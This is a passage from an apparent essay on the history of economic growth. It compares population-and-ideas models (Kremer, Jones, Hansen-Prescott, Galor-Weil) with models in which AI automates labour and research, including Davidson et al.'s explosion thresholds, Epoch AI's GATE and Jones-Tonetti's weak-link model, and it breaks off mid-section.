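Garfinkel leans towards the view that growth sped up in a few distinct accelerations, mostly for reasons outside the population data. He finds that most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. It was also very local. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain, yet historians typically think it made negligible technological progress in the same period. This would be surprising if population size were the main cause of innovation.

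Garfinkel also points out that South Korea has, for much of its history, grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea, so something other than size can hold growth back, and removing it can make growth surge. Before industrialization, nearly all energy came from plants, as food, fodder or firewood, which limited how much each person could use. Fossil fuels removed that limit. Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth is that growth in each era was irregular but stayed below a rough ceiling, which rose from one era to the next. He holds this view tentatively, and considers it at least about as plausible as noisy hyperbolic growth.

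Christiano accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. He still favours continuous acceleration, partly because a model with several stages needs more parameters. He also argues that growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the data improve, and that a sum of exponentials fits this pattern badly. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries would not look like a sum of exponentials either. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also caused a one-off surge in population around that time.

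The two also weigh the evidence differently. Christiano expects growth to speed up about once every few doublings of output. On that view, thousands of years with little growth contain few doublings, so they provide little evidence. If an acceleration is instead equally likely in any year, those years are strong evidence against a continuous trend.

The economic historian Anton Howes, also in the comments, describes growth as a series of many small steps. Each technology raises output quickly at first and then levels off. Tractors, for example, stop adding to growth once every farm that can use one has one. When the steps come close together, growth looks smooth and exponential, and when they are further apart, the economy seems to stagnate. If he is right, continuous and stepwise growth differ mainly in the size and spacing of the steps.

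In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration. If Garfinkel were right and better data refuted that pattern, Karnofsky would no longer rely on Roodman's projection. He would still see a good chance of explosive growth this century, because a new and faster stage could follow the industrial one. The argument from economic models would also remain, though with less support from history. Garfinkel partly agrees. He writes that two past jumps in the growth rate suggest a better than even chance of at least one more, depending on one's starting assumptions. That estimate does not specify when the next jump would come.

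### Which hypotheses survive

The historical record still rules out a constant growth rate, no matter how poor the early data are. Population rose from about 600 million in 1700 to 2.5 billion in 1950, or by 0.57% a year. If it had grown at that rate from 10,000 BCE to 1700, it would have multiplied by about 10^29, but the standard figures show a 150-fold increase. That increase is large enough to rule out complete stagnation before industrialization too, even if the earliest figure is several times too low.

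The case against B = 1 throughout the farming era is also fairly strong but less decisive, because it depends on the total for AD 1 and on how much random shocks could have delayed growth.

The historical record does not rule out continuous acceleration with a B between zero and roughly 0.7, nearly steady growth from the spread of farming until a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, or irregular bursts of growth under a ceiling that rose from one era to the next. The pre-industrial data are too poor to show which of these occurred, although the three possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

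## Population and idea models that explain the same history

Growth may have accelerated over thousands of years because larger populations produced more ideas, or because technology improved faster for reasons unrelated to population. Either explanation can reproduce the historical totals, but they lead to different forecasts once machines can do research. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gave the population explanation its simplest mathematical form.

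### How food and ideas produce hyperbolic growth

Kremer combined two older arguments. Thomas Malthus had held that population grows until living standards fall back to a minimum. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had held that more people means more inventors. In Kremer's model, people P work a fixed amount of land with technology A, and output is

Y = A·P^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra person has less land to work with. Kremer takes land's share of output, 1 − α, to be about one third. Income per person is Y/P = A/P^(1−α).

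Suppose population P adjusts immediately to keep income per person fixed. Then P^(1−α) must rise in proportion to technology A, so P rises in proportion to A³ when α = 2/3. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 3% more people at the same income.

For ideas, Kremer first assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that technology grows at the rate δP. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

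growth rate of P = δP/(1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1. The idea production function Ȧ = δP^λ A^(1−β) gives a more general result. Dividing by A and then replacing A with P^(1−α) yields

growth rate of P = constant × P^(λ − β(1−α))

so B = λ − β(1−α). While income stays constant, total output follows the same equation.

In the formula, a higher β lowers B, but only in proportion to land's share, because a small technological improvement supports many more potential inventors. With λ = 1 and β = 1, B is two thirds. With β = 3, the value that Jones (2021) found for recent US data, B falls to zero and growth is only exponential. If land's share is instead one tenth, which Kremer considers in a version with capital, the same β gives B = 0.7. Every value of B that the early population figures allow is therefore compatible with ideas getting much harder to find.

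### Why the acceleration stopped

Population cannot adjust instantly. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth rises with income in poor societies, peaks, and then falls in richer ones, where parents' time is worth more and children spend longer in education.

As technological progress speeds up, population has to grow faster to absorb the gains. It does so only if income is somewhat higher, so income rises slowly. Eventually technology could support more extra people each year than even the fastest population growth would add. Income then rises quickly and passes the level at which families start to have fewer children. The demographic transition therefore follows from the earlier acceleration, without an outside shock.

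Once population grows at a rate n that no longer rises with output, technology settles at the growth rate λn/β. Income per person grows more slowly than technology, because more people share the land:

growth of income per person = (λ/β − (1−α))·n = (B/β)·n

The same idea production function gives hyperbolic growth when population follows technology and steady growth when population does not. Steady growth requires β above zero, because with β = 0 technology would keep accelerating for as long as population grew.

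Kremer used both eras to estimate the exponents. He assumed that technology now grows at 2% a year and population at 1%, which makes λ/β equal to 2. He also assumed that B was 1 in the past. With α = 2/3, the only solution is λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, and income per person then grows at about 1.7% a year.

On this account, growth accelerated in the past because extra output produced extra people. The fitted parameter B combines λ, β and land's share, and it describes growth only while that link between output and population holds. Davidson dates the end of the link in the leading economies to about 1880, and argues that AI could restore the feedback loop if more output funded more AI systems and those systems found more ideas.

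Kremer's equations can be applied to the simplest case, in which machines could do everything people do. Firms would then build machines until another one no longer covered its cost, much as families once grew until food ran short. With the same λ, β and land's share, the growth rate would again rise with the exponent λ − β(1−α). The equations don't show whether machines can replace people in every task.

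### Jones: more people and more reward for inventing

Charles Jones built a more detailed model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999; published in 2001). In the model, people divide their time between work and raising children. As wages rise from a low level, people can afford more children. At higher wages, time spent raising children means giving up more income, and births fall. Mortality falls as consumption rises.

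Jones also lets the share of output that goes to inventors change for reasons outside the model. This share stands for patents, prizes, patronage and property rights in general, and it equals the share of workers who look for new ideas.

An industrial revolution happens in the model only if λ/β exceeds land's share, which is equivalent to B > 0. Otherwise, technology and population grow forever while living standards stay near the minimum.

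Jones simulated the world in steps of 25 years from 25,000 BC, with land's share at one third, λ = 3/4 and β = 1/2. He fitted the equations for births and deaths to 13 observations, several of them rough guesses. Without shocks, the simulation produces thousands of years of near-stagnation and then a sharp rise, but its population is consistently too large. He then chose a shock for each interval, either to the inventors' share or to productivity, so that the simulated population matched every figure exactly.

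In the matched simulation, the world found about 110,000 times as many ideas a year in the twentieth century as at the start. Jones attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, 4 to earlier ideas making later ones easier to find, and 245 to inventors' larger share of output. The last factor is a residual, because he chose the shares to fit the population data. It also depends on his assumption that inventors received 5% of output in the twentieth century. When he held the share at its nineteenth-century level of 0.4%, the Industrial Revolution came more than 300 years later.

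If Jones is right, feedback from population made an industrial revolution likely, but the size of the research effort largely determined when it came. The model contains no machines, and in its forecast growth eventually fades because births and deaths balance at high incomes and the number of researchers stops rising. Machines that did research would remove that limit, as long as firms kept building more of them.

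### Hansen and Prescott: from farms to factories

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, whose final version appeared in 2002, explain the change without any link from people to ideas. The economy can make the same good in two ways:

farms: Y = A_F · K^a · L^b · (land)^(1−a−b)

factories: Y = A_S · K^θ · L^(1−θ)

Here K is capital and L is labour. Technology improves at a constant rate in each sector, and the model does not explain why. At first only farms are worth running. Population grows just fast enough to absorb the improvements, so wages and the cost of capital stay constant. A factory's labour and capital therefore cost the same each year, while its productivity A_S rises. Eventually factories become profitable. Labour and capital move into them, land becomes less important, and income per person starts to rise.

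Hansen and Prescott treat one period of the model as 35 years and set population growth in the farming era so that consumption stays constant. They compare the model with English wages and rents since the Middle Ages and with modern productivity. Farm technology in the model improves at a constant rate, so population grows exponentially before industry, without a long acceleration in its growth rate. The pre-industrial data are too poor for this to be strong evidence against the model.

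If machines could do all the work in the factory sector, output would be proportional to the stock of machines, K. Reinvestment would then make the economy grow at a rate proportional to A_S. Since A_S rises exponentially by assumption, the growth rate would rise without bound, but output would be finite at every date (a Type I explosion). If A_S stopped rising, the growth rate would be constant. Automating research would make no difference, because the model does not include research.

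### Galor and Weil: education and family size

Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory, published in 2000, also starts with population limited by land and a larger population producing faster technological progress. Progress then makes education more valuable, and parents respond by having fewer children and educating each one more. Better-educated children speed up progress further. In Jones's account, this trade-off between the number of children and their education is the model's only source of the demographic transition, because mortality does not respond to technology. In the theory, an industrial revolution follows inevitably from the starting conditions.

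Galor and Weil derived the sequence of eras qualitatively and did not fit it to data. Their theory gives no direct forecast for AI, because growth in its modern era depends on people's education. Machines that did the work of educated people would restore the link between output and the number of inventors, but machines that only made education less valuable would weaken the force that drives both smaller families and faster progress.

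### Observational equivalence

Two models are observationally equivalent for a given set of variables and dates if each can produce any pattern of data the other can, with the same probability, under some choice of its parameters. No amount of such data can then favour either model. The historical record is so poor that nearly equivalent models are also impossible to tell apart. The models may still disagree about the future, because the equivalence covers only the given variables and dates.

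Sometimes the equivalence does not affect forecasts of output. In Jones's model, one parameter sets how strongly ideas raise output and another sets how past ideas affect research. He notes that for any value of the first, some value of the second leaves population, consumption and productivity unchanged. Choosing the first value therefore amounts to choosing the units for ideas.

In the same model, Jones could match the population record with several values of β by adjusting the inventors' share, so his results for the past barely depend on β. But the choice of β does affect the level that the simulated world population later reaches. It levels off at about 25 billion with β = 1/2 and passes 250 billion with β = 1.

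In one of Kremer's examples, λ = 0 and β = −3, so people contribute nothing to technology and each advance makes the next one easier. The growth rate of technology, A, is then proportional to A³. While food limits population, population is also proportional to A³, so its growth rate is proportional to its size, as it is in a model where people produce the ideas. Population figures from before the demographic transition therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

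Modern data can distinguish between these models. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so with β = −3 its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not. Kremer concedes that β could have been −3 until recently and then changed, but finds this less plausible than a model in which research needs people. This concession matters for forecasting because a model in which technology follows a preset path over time can fit any past.

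### Two models with almost the same past

A small example shows how far such forecasts can diverge. In both models, output is Y = A·L^(2/3), where L is the workforce.

In the feedback model, the workforce grows until income returns to a fixed level, and ideas come from research with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.15. This gives B = 0.3 − 0.15/3 = 0.25. In the timetable model, nothing responds to output. The workforce grows by 0.037% a year until 1 CE and by 0.074% a year until 1700, and technology grows a third as fast, which keeps income constant. Both models begin with 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and reach 600 million in 1700. The table compares them with the figures Kremer used.

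| Year | Feedback model | Timetable model | Kremer's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| 5000 BCE | 17 million | 26 million | 5 million |
| AD 1 | 174 million | 170 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 344 million | 357 million | 265 million |
| 1700 | 600 million | 600 million | 610 million |

Where the models differ most, in 5000 BCE, they are closer to each other than either is to the recorded figure.

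After 1700, both models use the recorded workforce, and neither reaches modern growth without an outside change. In the feedback model, that change is a larger share of people going into research, as in Jones's simulation, and in the timetable model it is a switch to faster rates. In both models, technology now grows at 2% a year and the workforce at 1%, so output grows at about 2.7%. Both forecast that this will continue for as long as the workforce grows at 1%.

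Suppose machines take over all work, including research, and their number grows in proportion to output. If today's output, technology and workforce are each set to 1, L equals Y, and the production function becomes Y = A·Y^(2/3), or Y = A³, so output grows three times as fast as technology. In the feedback model, machines also speed up research, and output grows at 6% × Y^0.25. In the timetable model, technology continues to grow at 2%, so output grows at 6%. A forecaster who kept taking the workforce from outside the model would still expect 2.7% growth. The next table gives output as a multiple of its level at automation, with annual growth in brackets.

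| Years after automation | Feedback model | Timetable model, machines as workers | Timetable model, workforce set from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.2 (8.6%) | 3.3 (6%) | 1.7 (2.7%) |
| 40 | 39 (15%) | 11 (6%) | 2.9 (2.7%) |
| 60 | 10,000 (60%) | 37 (6%) | 5.0 (2.7%) |

Growth in the feedback model passes 30% after 53 years and reaches a singularity after 67. These dates follow from round numbers and are not forecasts. Growth jumps from 2.7% to 6% when output can create more workers, but it accelerates from there only if more workers also produce technology faster. Fitting the historical totals more closely would not show whether they do.

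### Evidence that could separate the models

English history supports the link from income to population. In Hansen and Prescott's data, real wages in 1264 were the same as the average for 1750–1800. Between 1410 and 1510, after the Black Death, population was about a third below its trend and wages were more than 50% above normal. Rents fell when population fell and rose when it recovered. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the same theory across countries and found that, before 1500, those with better technology had denser populations but not higher incomes. However, they relied on the *Atlas* figures that Guinnane criticises. Kremer's model and Hansen and Prescott's both include this link, so the evidence does not favour either.

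Population growth within large regions is weak evidence about whether people produce ideas. Kremer found that growth rose with population in Europe, China and India separately, but any accelerating series shows the same correlation, whatever caused the acceleration. The three regions also exchanged technology, so each benefited from inventors outside its own population.

Comparing the most populous countries with the most inventive ones tests the theory no better. Kremer allows that poor people may have less chance to invent. When land's share is one third, a population increase caused by something outside the model slows technological progress only if each person's chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income. The effect of poverty on invention could help explain why populous countries such as China and India had low research productivity, but allowing for it also makes the theory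 harder to refute.

Isolated populations provide a better test because they can be compared over the same period and differ only in size. Rising seas after the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and almost entirely from one another. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500. Kremer set the model's research productivity to match the Old World's population density, then used the model to calculate the density of the other regions.

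| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | not calculated |

Technology levels followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after they became isolated. If population had no effect, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions whose populations survived, and 1 in 120 for all five.

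This is the best evidence that people produce technology, but it is only one ranking of five places, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. The model matches the ranking better than the numbers. It predicts less than a sixth of the recorded density of the Americas, and it requires research to be about six times as productive as Kremer's regressions on world population suggest. The result supports a positive effect of population more than any particular value of B.

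On a separate point, the history of land values fits Hansen and Prescott's model better than Kremer's. US farmland was worth 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9% in 1990, a decline that Kremer's model cannot explain because it keeps land's share constant. The two theories are still compatible, since factories could have replaced farms as the main use of labour while a growing population produced the ideas.

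Patents record inventions more directly, but they cover only recent centuries, when the link between food and population was already weakening. The number of patents also depends on the law. Jones inferred the share of output that went to inventors from population figures rather than from patents. He leaves open whether inventors were better rewarded in the early civilisations, where his series has a peak.

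Falling fertility will provide another test, because if the workforce stops growing, technology growth should slow in the feedback model but not in the timetable model. With the example's β of 0.15, however, technology growth in the feedback model would fall only from 2% to about 1.7% over 50 years, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. With β = 3, it would fall to 0.5%.

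## Growth models in which AI replaces labour

If machines could do everything people do, more output could again lead to more workers, as it did before the demographic transition. Growth models differ on how much of the work machines would have to take over before growth accelerated, and on which work matters most.

### When machines do all the work

In the standard model, output is

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

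where A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and α is now capital's share of income, about one third. Firms reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year. With a fixed workforce, doubling the capital raises output by only about 26% but doubles the amount that wears out. Eventually, investment only replaces old machines, and growth stops unless technology improves. If A rises at rate g, output per person grows at g/(1−α) in the long run.

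If capital can also do the work of labour, doubling it doubles both inputs and therefore doubles output. The equations become

Y = A·K

growth rate of K = sA − d

Here A is the value of a unit of capital's annual output divided by the unit's cost. The growth rate does not depend on the size of the economy, so growth continues at the same percentage indefinitely, even without new technology.

That percentage could still be low. If s is 20% and d is 5%, growth of 30% a year requires A = 1.75, so machines must produce output worth their own cost in about seven months. If they took three years, the economy would grow by less than 2% a year.

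Erdil and Besiroglu estimated what this would require in dollars. Their model has AI workers and ordinary capital, with labour's share at 70% and no technological progress. If s is the share of output reinvested, growth exceeds 30% a year when an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000. They assumed the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that AI software could match its efficiency. At the chip prices of the time, an AI worker would then cost about $15,000, and reinvesting 20% of output would be enough for 30% growth. Western countries have saved about 20% of output.

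Growth in this model is proportional to s and inversely proportional to the 0.7th power of the cost of an AI worker. If that cost were $150,000 instead of $15,000, growth would be about 6% before depreciation. The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not robot bodies, so it is probably too low for physical work.

Trammell and Korinek point out that wages rise with technology, so a machine that can do any job eventually becomes worth building at almost any cost, even if that cost never falls. If such machines each cost ten times as much as a worker and wages rose by 2% a year, firms would start building them after about 116 years.

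### Why research adds increasing returns

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider what happens if technology keeps improving at rate g after machines have taken over production. Output then grows at g + sA − d, which leads to a Type I explosion, as full automation would in Hansen and Prescott's factory sector. People might save less as they became richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about preferences, saving would not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

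If machines also do the research, reinvestment raises technology (A) as well as capital (K). Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A·K^b, where b can be below 1 because an input such as land may be fixed. Doubling both the machines and cumulative research effort multiplies output by 2^(b+r), where r is again the returns to research effort. When b + r is above 1, output more than doubles, and reinvesting it produces hyperbolic growth.

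Erdil and Besiroglu use r = 0.32 for the US economy, so b needs to exceed only 0.68. At b = 0.68, doubling the machines multiplies output by 1.60 and doubling research multiplies it by 1.25, so doubling both doubles output. This result holds only if machines do all the work in both production and research.

A fixed supply of land and other natural resources makes little difference in this model. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%, so b would be at least 0.95. Even if research did not speed up, long-run growth would rise from about 1.5 times g to 20 times g, assuming the share stays at 5%. If resources became a tighter bottleneck as output grew, growth would eventually slow, though possibly after a long acceleration.

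Automating only research has a weaker effect. People still make the goods, so output and the stock of research machines grow only in proportion to technology. An explosion then requires r above 1, as in Ord's example of AI software research. If r is one third and the population grows at 1% a year, automating research raises long-run technology growth only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year under Trammell and Korinek's formula.

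Growth could still be rapid for a time. By one calculation, if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months. Faster research could also lead sooner to machines that replace people in production.

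### Automating one task at a time

Machines have been replacing labour task by task for two centuries, and a model of AI should account for that history. Aghion and colleagues begin with Joseph Zeira's model, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. The exponent α is then the share of tasks that machines do. Raising it from one third to two thirds doubles long-run growth per person, from 1.5 times g to 3 times g. In this model, growth and capital's share of income rise steadily as automation spreads, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

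Aghion and colleagues therefore assume that σ is below 1. As machines produce more, their products become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Agricultural output, for example, has grown enormously while agriculture's share of GDP has fallen towards zero. The economist William Baumol described this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, in 1967.

In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet GDP growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income stays near one third. Workers earn the other two thirds by doing a shrinking set of tasks, which are valuable because the rest of production depends on them. Growth comes from concentrating the same workforce on fewer tasks. With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% growth.

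This steady path requires automation to be the only form of technical progress and not to be too fast relative to investment. If the machines also get better, the growth rate or capital's share usually rises over time. Past stability is therefore compatible with the model but does not follow from it.

The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose AI takes over some research tasks and then no more. With σ below 1, human researchers soon become the bottleneck, so technology reaches a higher level but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction x of the remaining research tasks each year, and the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology grows at

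g = (n + x/(1−σ))/β

if λ is 1. With σ = 0.5, β = 3 and both n and x at 1%, growth is 1% a year instead of 0.33%. The rate triples but does not accelerate.

When σ is 1, growth can explode even if people still do many of the tasks. Let ξ be the share of research tasks that machines do. Capital grows in line with output, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1/(1−α)% and research effort by ξ/(1−α)%. The same improvement makes further ideas harder to find by β%. Growth explodes if

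ξ/(1−α) > β

If machines do half the tasks in both production and research, the left side of the inequality is 1, so growth is explosive only if β is below 1. General US research fits a β of about 3, which is far too high for explosive growth in this case.

Aghion and colleagues also describe limits that could remain after full automation. New ideas might be so hard to find that even an AI that understood all existing knowledge would make slower and slower progress. Natural laws might also limit productivity in some essential tasks. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become. If σ is below 1, output would remain finite even if AI became infinitely productive at the other tasks.

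AI could also limit growth by weakening the incentive to innovate. In a model in their appendix, machines do one stage of innovation and people do another. Faster machines make each invention obsolete sooner, which reduces what firms can earn from human research. In the extreme case, innovation and growth taper off.

### Feedback between research sectors

The models above have one research sector. Davidson and colleagues divide research into software, hardware and everything else, because AI can improve its own software and chips as well as general technology. In their model, the amount of AI labour depends on how many chips the economy buys, how much computation the chips provide and how much work the software gets out of that computation.

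AI does a share f of the tasks that people used to do in each sector. The subscripts Y, S, H and A stand for final goods, software research, hardware research and other research. Growth explodes if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/[(1−α)β_A] > 1

Each research sector has its own β, and λ is 1, so 1/β is the sector's returns to research effort.

The condition follows from tracing the effects of a 1% increase in AI labour. This increase raises research effort on software by f_S%, which eventually improves the software by f_S/β_S%. Better software increases AI labour by the same percentage. Hardware research works the same way. The software and hardware terms together make up a technological feedback loop, in which AI improves the tools that produce more AI.

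The other two terms describe an economic loop, in which extra output pays for more chips. Using 1% more AI labour to produce final goods raises output by f_Y% once ordinary capital has adjusted. Using 1% more in other research improves general technology by f_A/β_A%, and the extra investment that follows multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1−α). If all four terms add up to more than 1, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger one.

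Davidson and colleagues set β_S to about 1, β_H to 0.2 and β_A to 3.1, based on how research effort and technology grew in the past. With α at one third, the sectors have very different weights:

| Sector | Weight of f in the sum | Share of tasks AI must do if it works only there |
|---|---|---|
| Final goods | 1 | borderline at 100% |
| Software research | about 1 | borderline at 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
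| Other research | 0.48 | not possible even at 100% |

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is 1/7.48, or 13%. If AI does tasks only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 17%. A task counts only if AI does it without a person, so that adding AI labour alone can increase the amount done.

The threshold is low mainly because of hardware. With AI only in final goods and other research, it would be 67%. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for all four sectors would be 29%.

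Automation below the 13% threshold can still raise the growth rate permanently. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth. The effect is larger close to the threshold, because each increase in AI labour then produces an almost equal increase in the next round.

In another simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. With these shares, the sum is about 1.3. Automating software research alone would put it at about 1, so automating 5% of tasks elsewhere moves it clearly above the threshold.

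Besides the threshold, the six-year figure depends on Davidson and colleagues' choices to calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI progress and to leave out bottlenecks between tasks. They call the simulation illustrative and note that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. Physical limits on building chips could also delay it.

### How fast automation must advance

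All these thresholds assume that σ between tasks is 1, so AI's contribution to a sector stays at f no matter how many AI workers there are. Critics object that this assumption requires σ to take a single exact value. If σ is below 1, a growing AI workforce produces so much of the automated tasks that producing more hardly raises output. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening. Jones and Tonetti, whose model includes such weak links, project slower growth.

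The dampening can be strong. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI does 20% of the tasks in every sector, and every task initially receives the same amount of labour, human or artificial. The sum in the explosion condition starts at about 1.5. If AI takes over no further tasks, its weight in production falls below 13% once the AI workforce has grown by about 60%, and growth is no longer explosive.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. A formula that Aghion and colleagues use to find when capital's share of income stays constant gives an idea of how fast that is. For AI's weight to stay constant, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks must grow at 1 − σ times the growth rate of AI workers per person. The table applies this formula to the example.

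| AI workers per person, relative to the start | AI's weight if it still does 20% of tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep a weight of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.025% | 89% |

If the AI workforce doubled every year, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks would have to rise by 41% a year. The required pace increases as growth accelerates, and for output to become infinite at some date, AI would have to take over the last human task by then. With σ below 1, growth therefore depends more on how quickly AI can learn the hardest tasks than on whether it has passed 13%.

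### GATE: simulating the transition

The research group Epoch AI built a simulation model, *GATE* (2025), in which the pace of automation depends on investment. It has three linked modules. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better algorithms. The second uses that computing power to determine which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" it can supply for each. The third calculates economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

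GATE ranks tasks by the amount of computation needed to train an AI that can do them. A model too small for a task can sometimes do it by using more computation each time it runs, up to a limit. Developers therefore have to choose how large a model to train. A larger model takes more computation to train, which leaves less for running it, but each digital worker then needs less computation on difficult tasks.

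An imaginary planner chooses how much to consume and how much to spend on chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, to maximise the discounted value of consumption. Unlike real investors, the planner in the basic version knows in advance how much computing power full automation requires. Users can add uncertainty, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment and slow automation. They can also make the planner ignore some of the benefits of research to society, which leads to too little investment in AI. In either case, expanding capital quickly is costly, which slows the transition.

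GATE assumes that tasks are complements, so its results depend strongly on σ and on what displaced workers do. By default, these workers move immediately to tasks that AI cannot yet do, but the model can also be set so that they never find other work. The table, calculated from GATE's equations, shows the largest factor by which AI could multiply the economy's total labour input if it could do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks.

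| Tasks automated | σ = 0.25, workers do not move | σ = 0.25, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers do not move | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 464 | 100 | 10,000 |

Without a fixed input such as land, output would rise by the same factors once capital had caught up. Epoch AI calls the default setting relatively aggressive and the alternative extremely conservative. The choice between them matters most late in the transition. With σ = 0.5, retraining doubles the possible gain when half of the tasks are automated and multiplies it by 100 when 99% are.

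Trammell and Korinek report that GATE, whose calibration is partly speculative, predicts that research could be almost fully automated within several years, followed by rapid growth. The date depends on how much computation the hardest tasks need. GATE also places all tasks on one scale of difficulty, without distinguishing mental from manual work, so it cannot represent a long period in which AI does most office work but little physical work.

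GATE also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes its forecasts too low. It keeps the list of tasks fixed, which raises them, because technology has often created new kinds of work for people. Trammell and Korinek think new tasks could make full automation more distant than current lists of tasks suggest, but they do not expect them to prevent it, because human abilities are finite and machines that had all of them could do the new tasks too.

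## Projections based on the measured history of automation

Jones and Tonetti measured how quickly American firms have replaced labour with machines since 1950 and how much growth this produced, then used the results to project the effects of AI. In the models of Aghion and colleagues and in GATE, by contrast, the pace of automation comes from an assumption or from the cost of computing power. Jones and Tonetti published their measurements and two projections in a preliminary paper in March 2026, and have since revised some of the numbers.

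### How weak links limit output

The economy in their model performs a fixed set of tasks:

Y = Z·[Σ a_i·Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

Y_i = m_i·K_i + h_i·L_i

Y_i is the amount of task i that gets done, and a_i is the task's importance. K_i and L_i are the capital and labour that firms assign to it. One unit of capital does m_i units of the task and one worker does h_i units, so machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task. Z covers productivity gains that are not specific to any one task, such as better products.

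When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks towards zero as more of the task gets done. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a weight of 0.1 and done in the amount 1, so output is 1. With σ = 0.3, the exponent is −7/3. If machines do unlimited amounts of nine tasks, those nine terms fall to zero and only the tenth, 0.1, remains. Output then rises only to 0.1^(−3/7), or about 2.7.

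More generally, if s is the share of GDP that pays for the tasks in question, unlimited productivity in them multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table gives this factor for several values of σ.

| σ | Tasks worth 2% of GDP | Tasks worth a third of GDP | Tasks worth 90% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 1,000 |

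Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, or half of labour's share. With that share and σ = 0.3, perfect automation of everything a person can do at a computer would raise US GDP by less than a fifth.

Like GATE's more conservative setting, this calculation assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be nearly half. Firms would also build more machines as output rose, so the table shows only the immediate effect of automation.

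Jones and Tonetti offer two kinds of evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is low. The first is estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, so they should exceed σ. The second is the share of income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing would have raised that share.

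### When firms switch to machines

Firms use a machine for a task when it costs less per unit of work than a person. With w for the yearly wage and r for the yearly cost of a unit of capital, the condition is

m_i/r ≥ h_i/w

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and completes 300 units of a task, which is $200 per unit. A machine that costs $100,000 a year and completes 400 units costs $250 per unit, so the firm keeps the worker. If a better model completes 500 units, the two costs are equal and the firm is about to switch. A rise in wages can have the same effect even if the machine doesn't improve.

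Because the machine and the worker cost the same at the moment of switching, the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. Automation's contribution to growth is therefore zero if one counts only the moment of switching. Jones and Tonetti also count the later improvements.

### Measuring automation since 1950

Their accounting rests on this equation:

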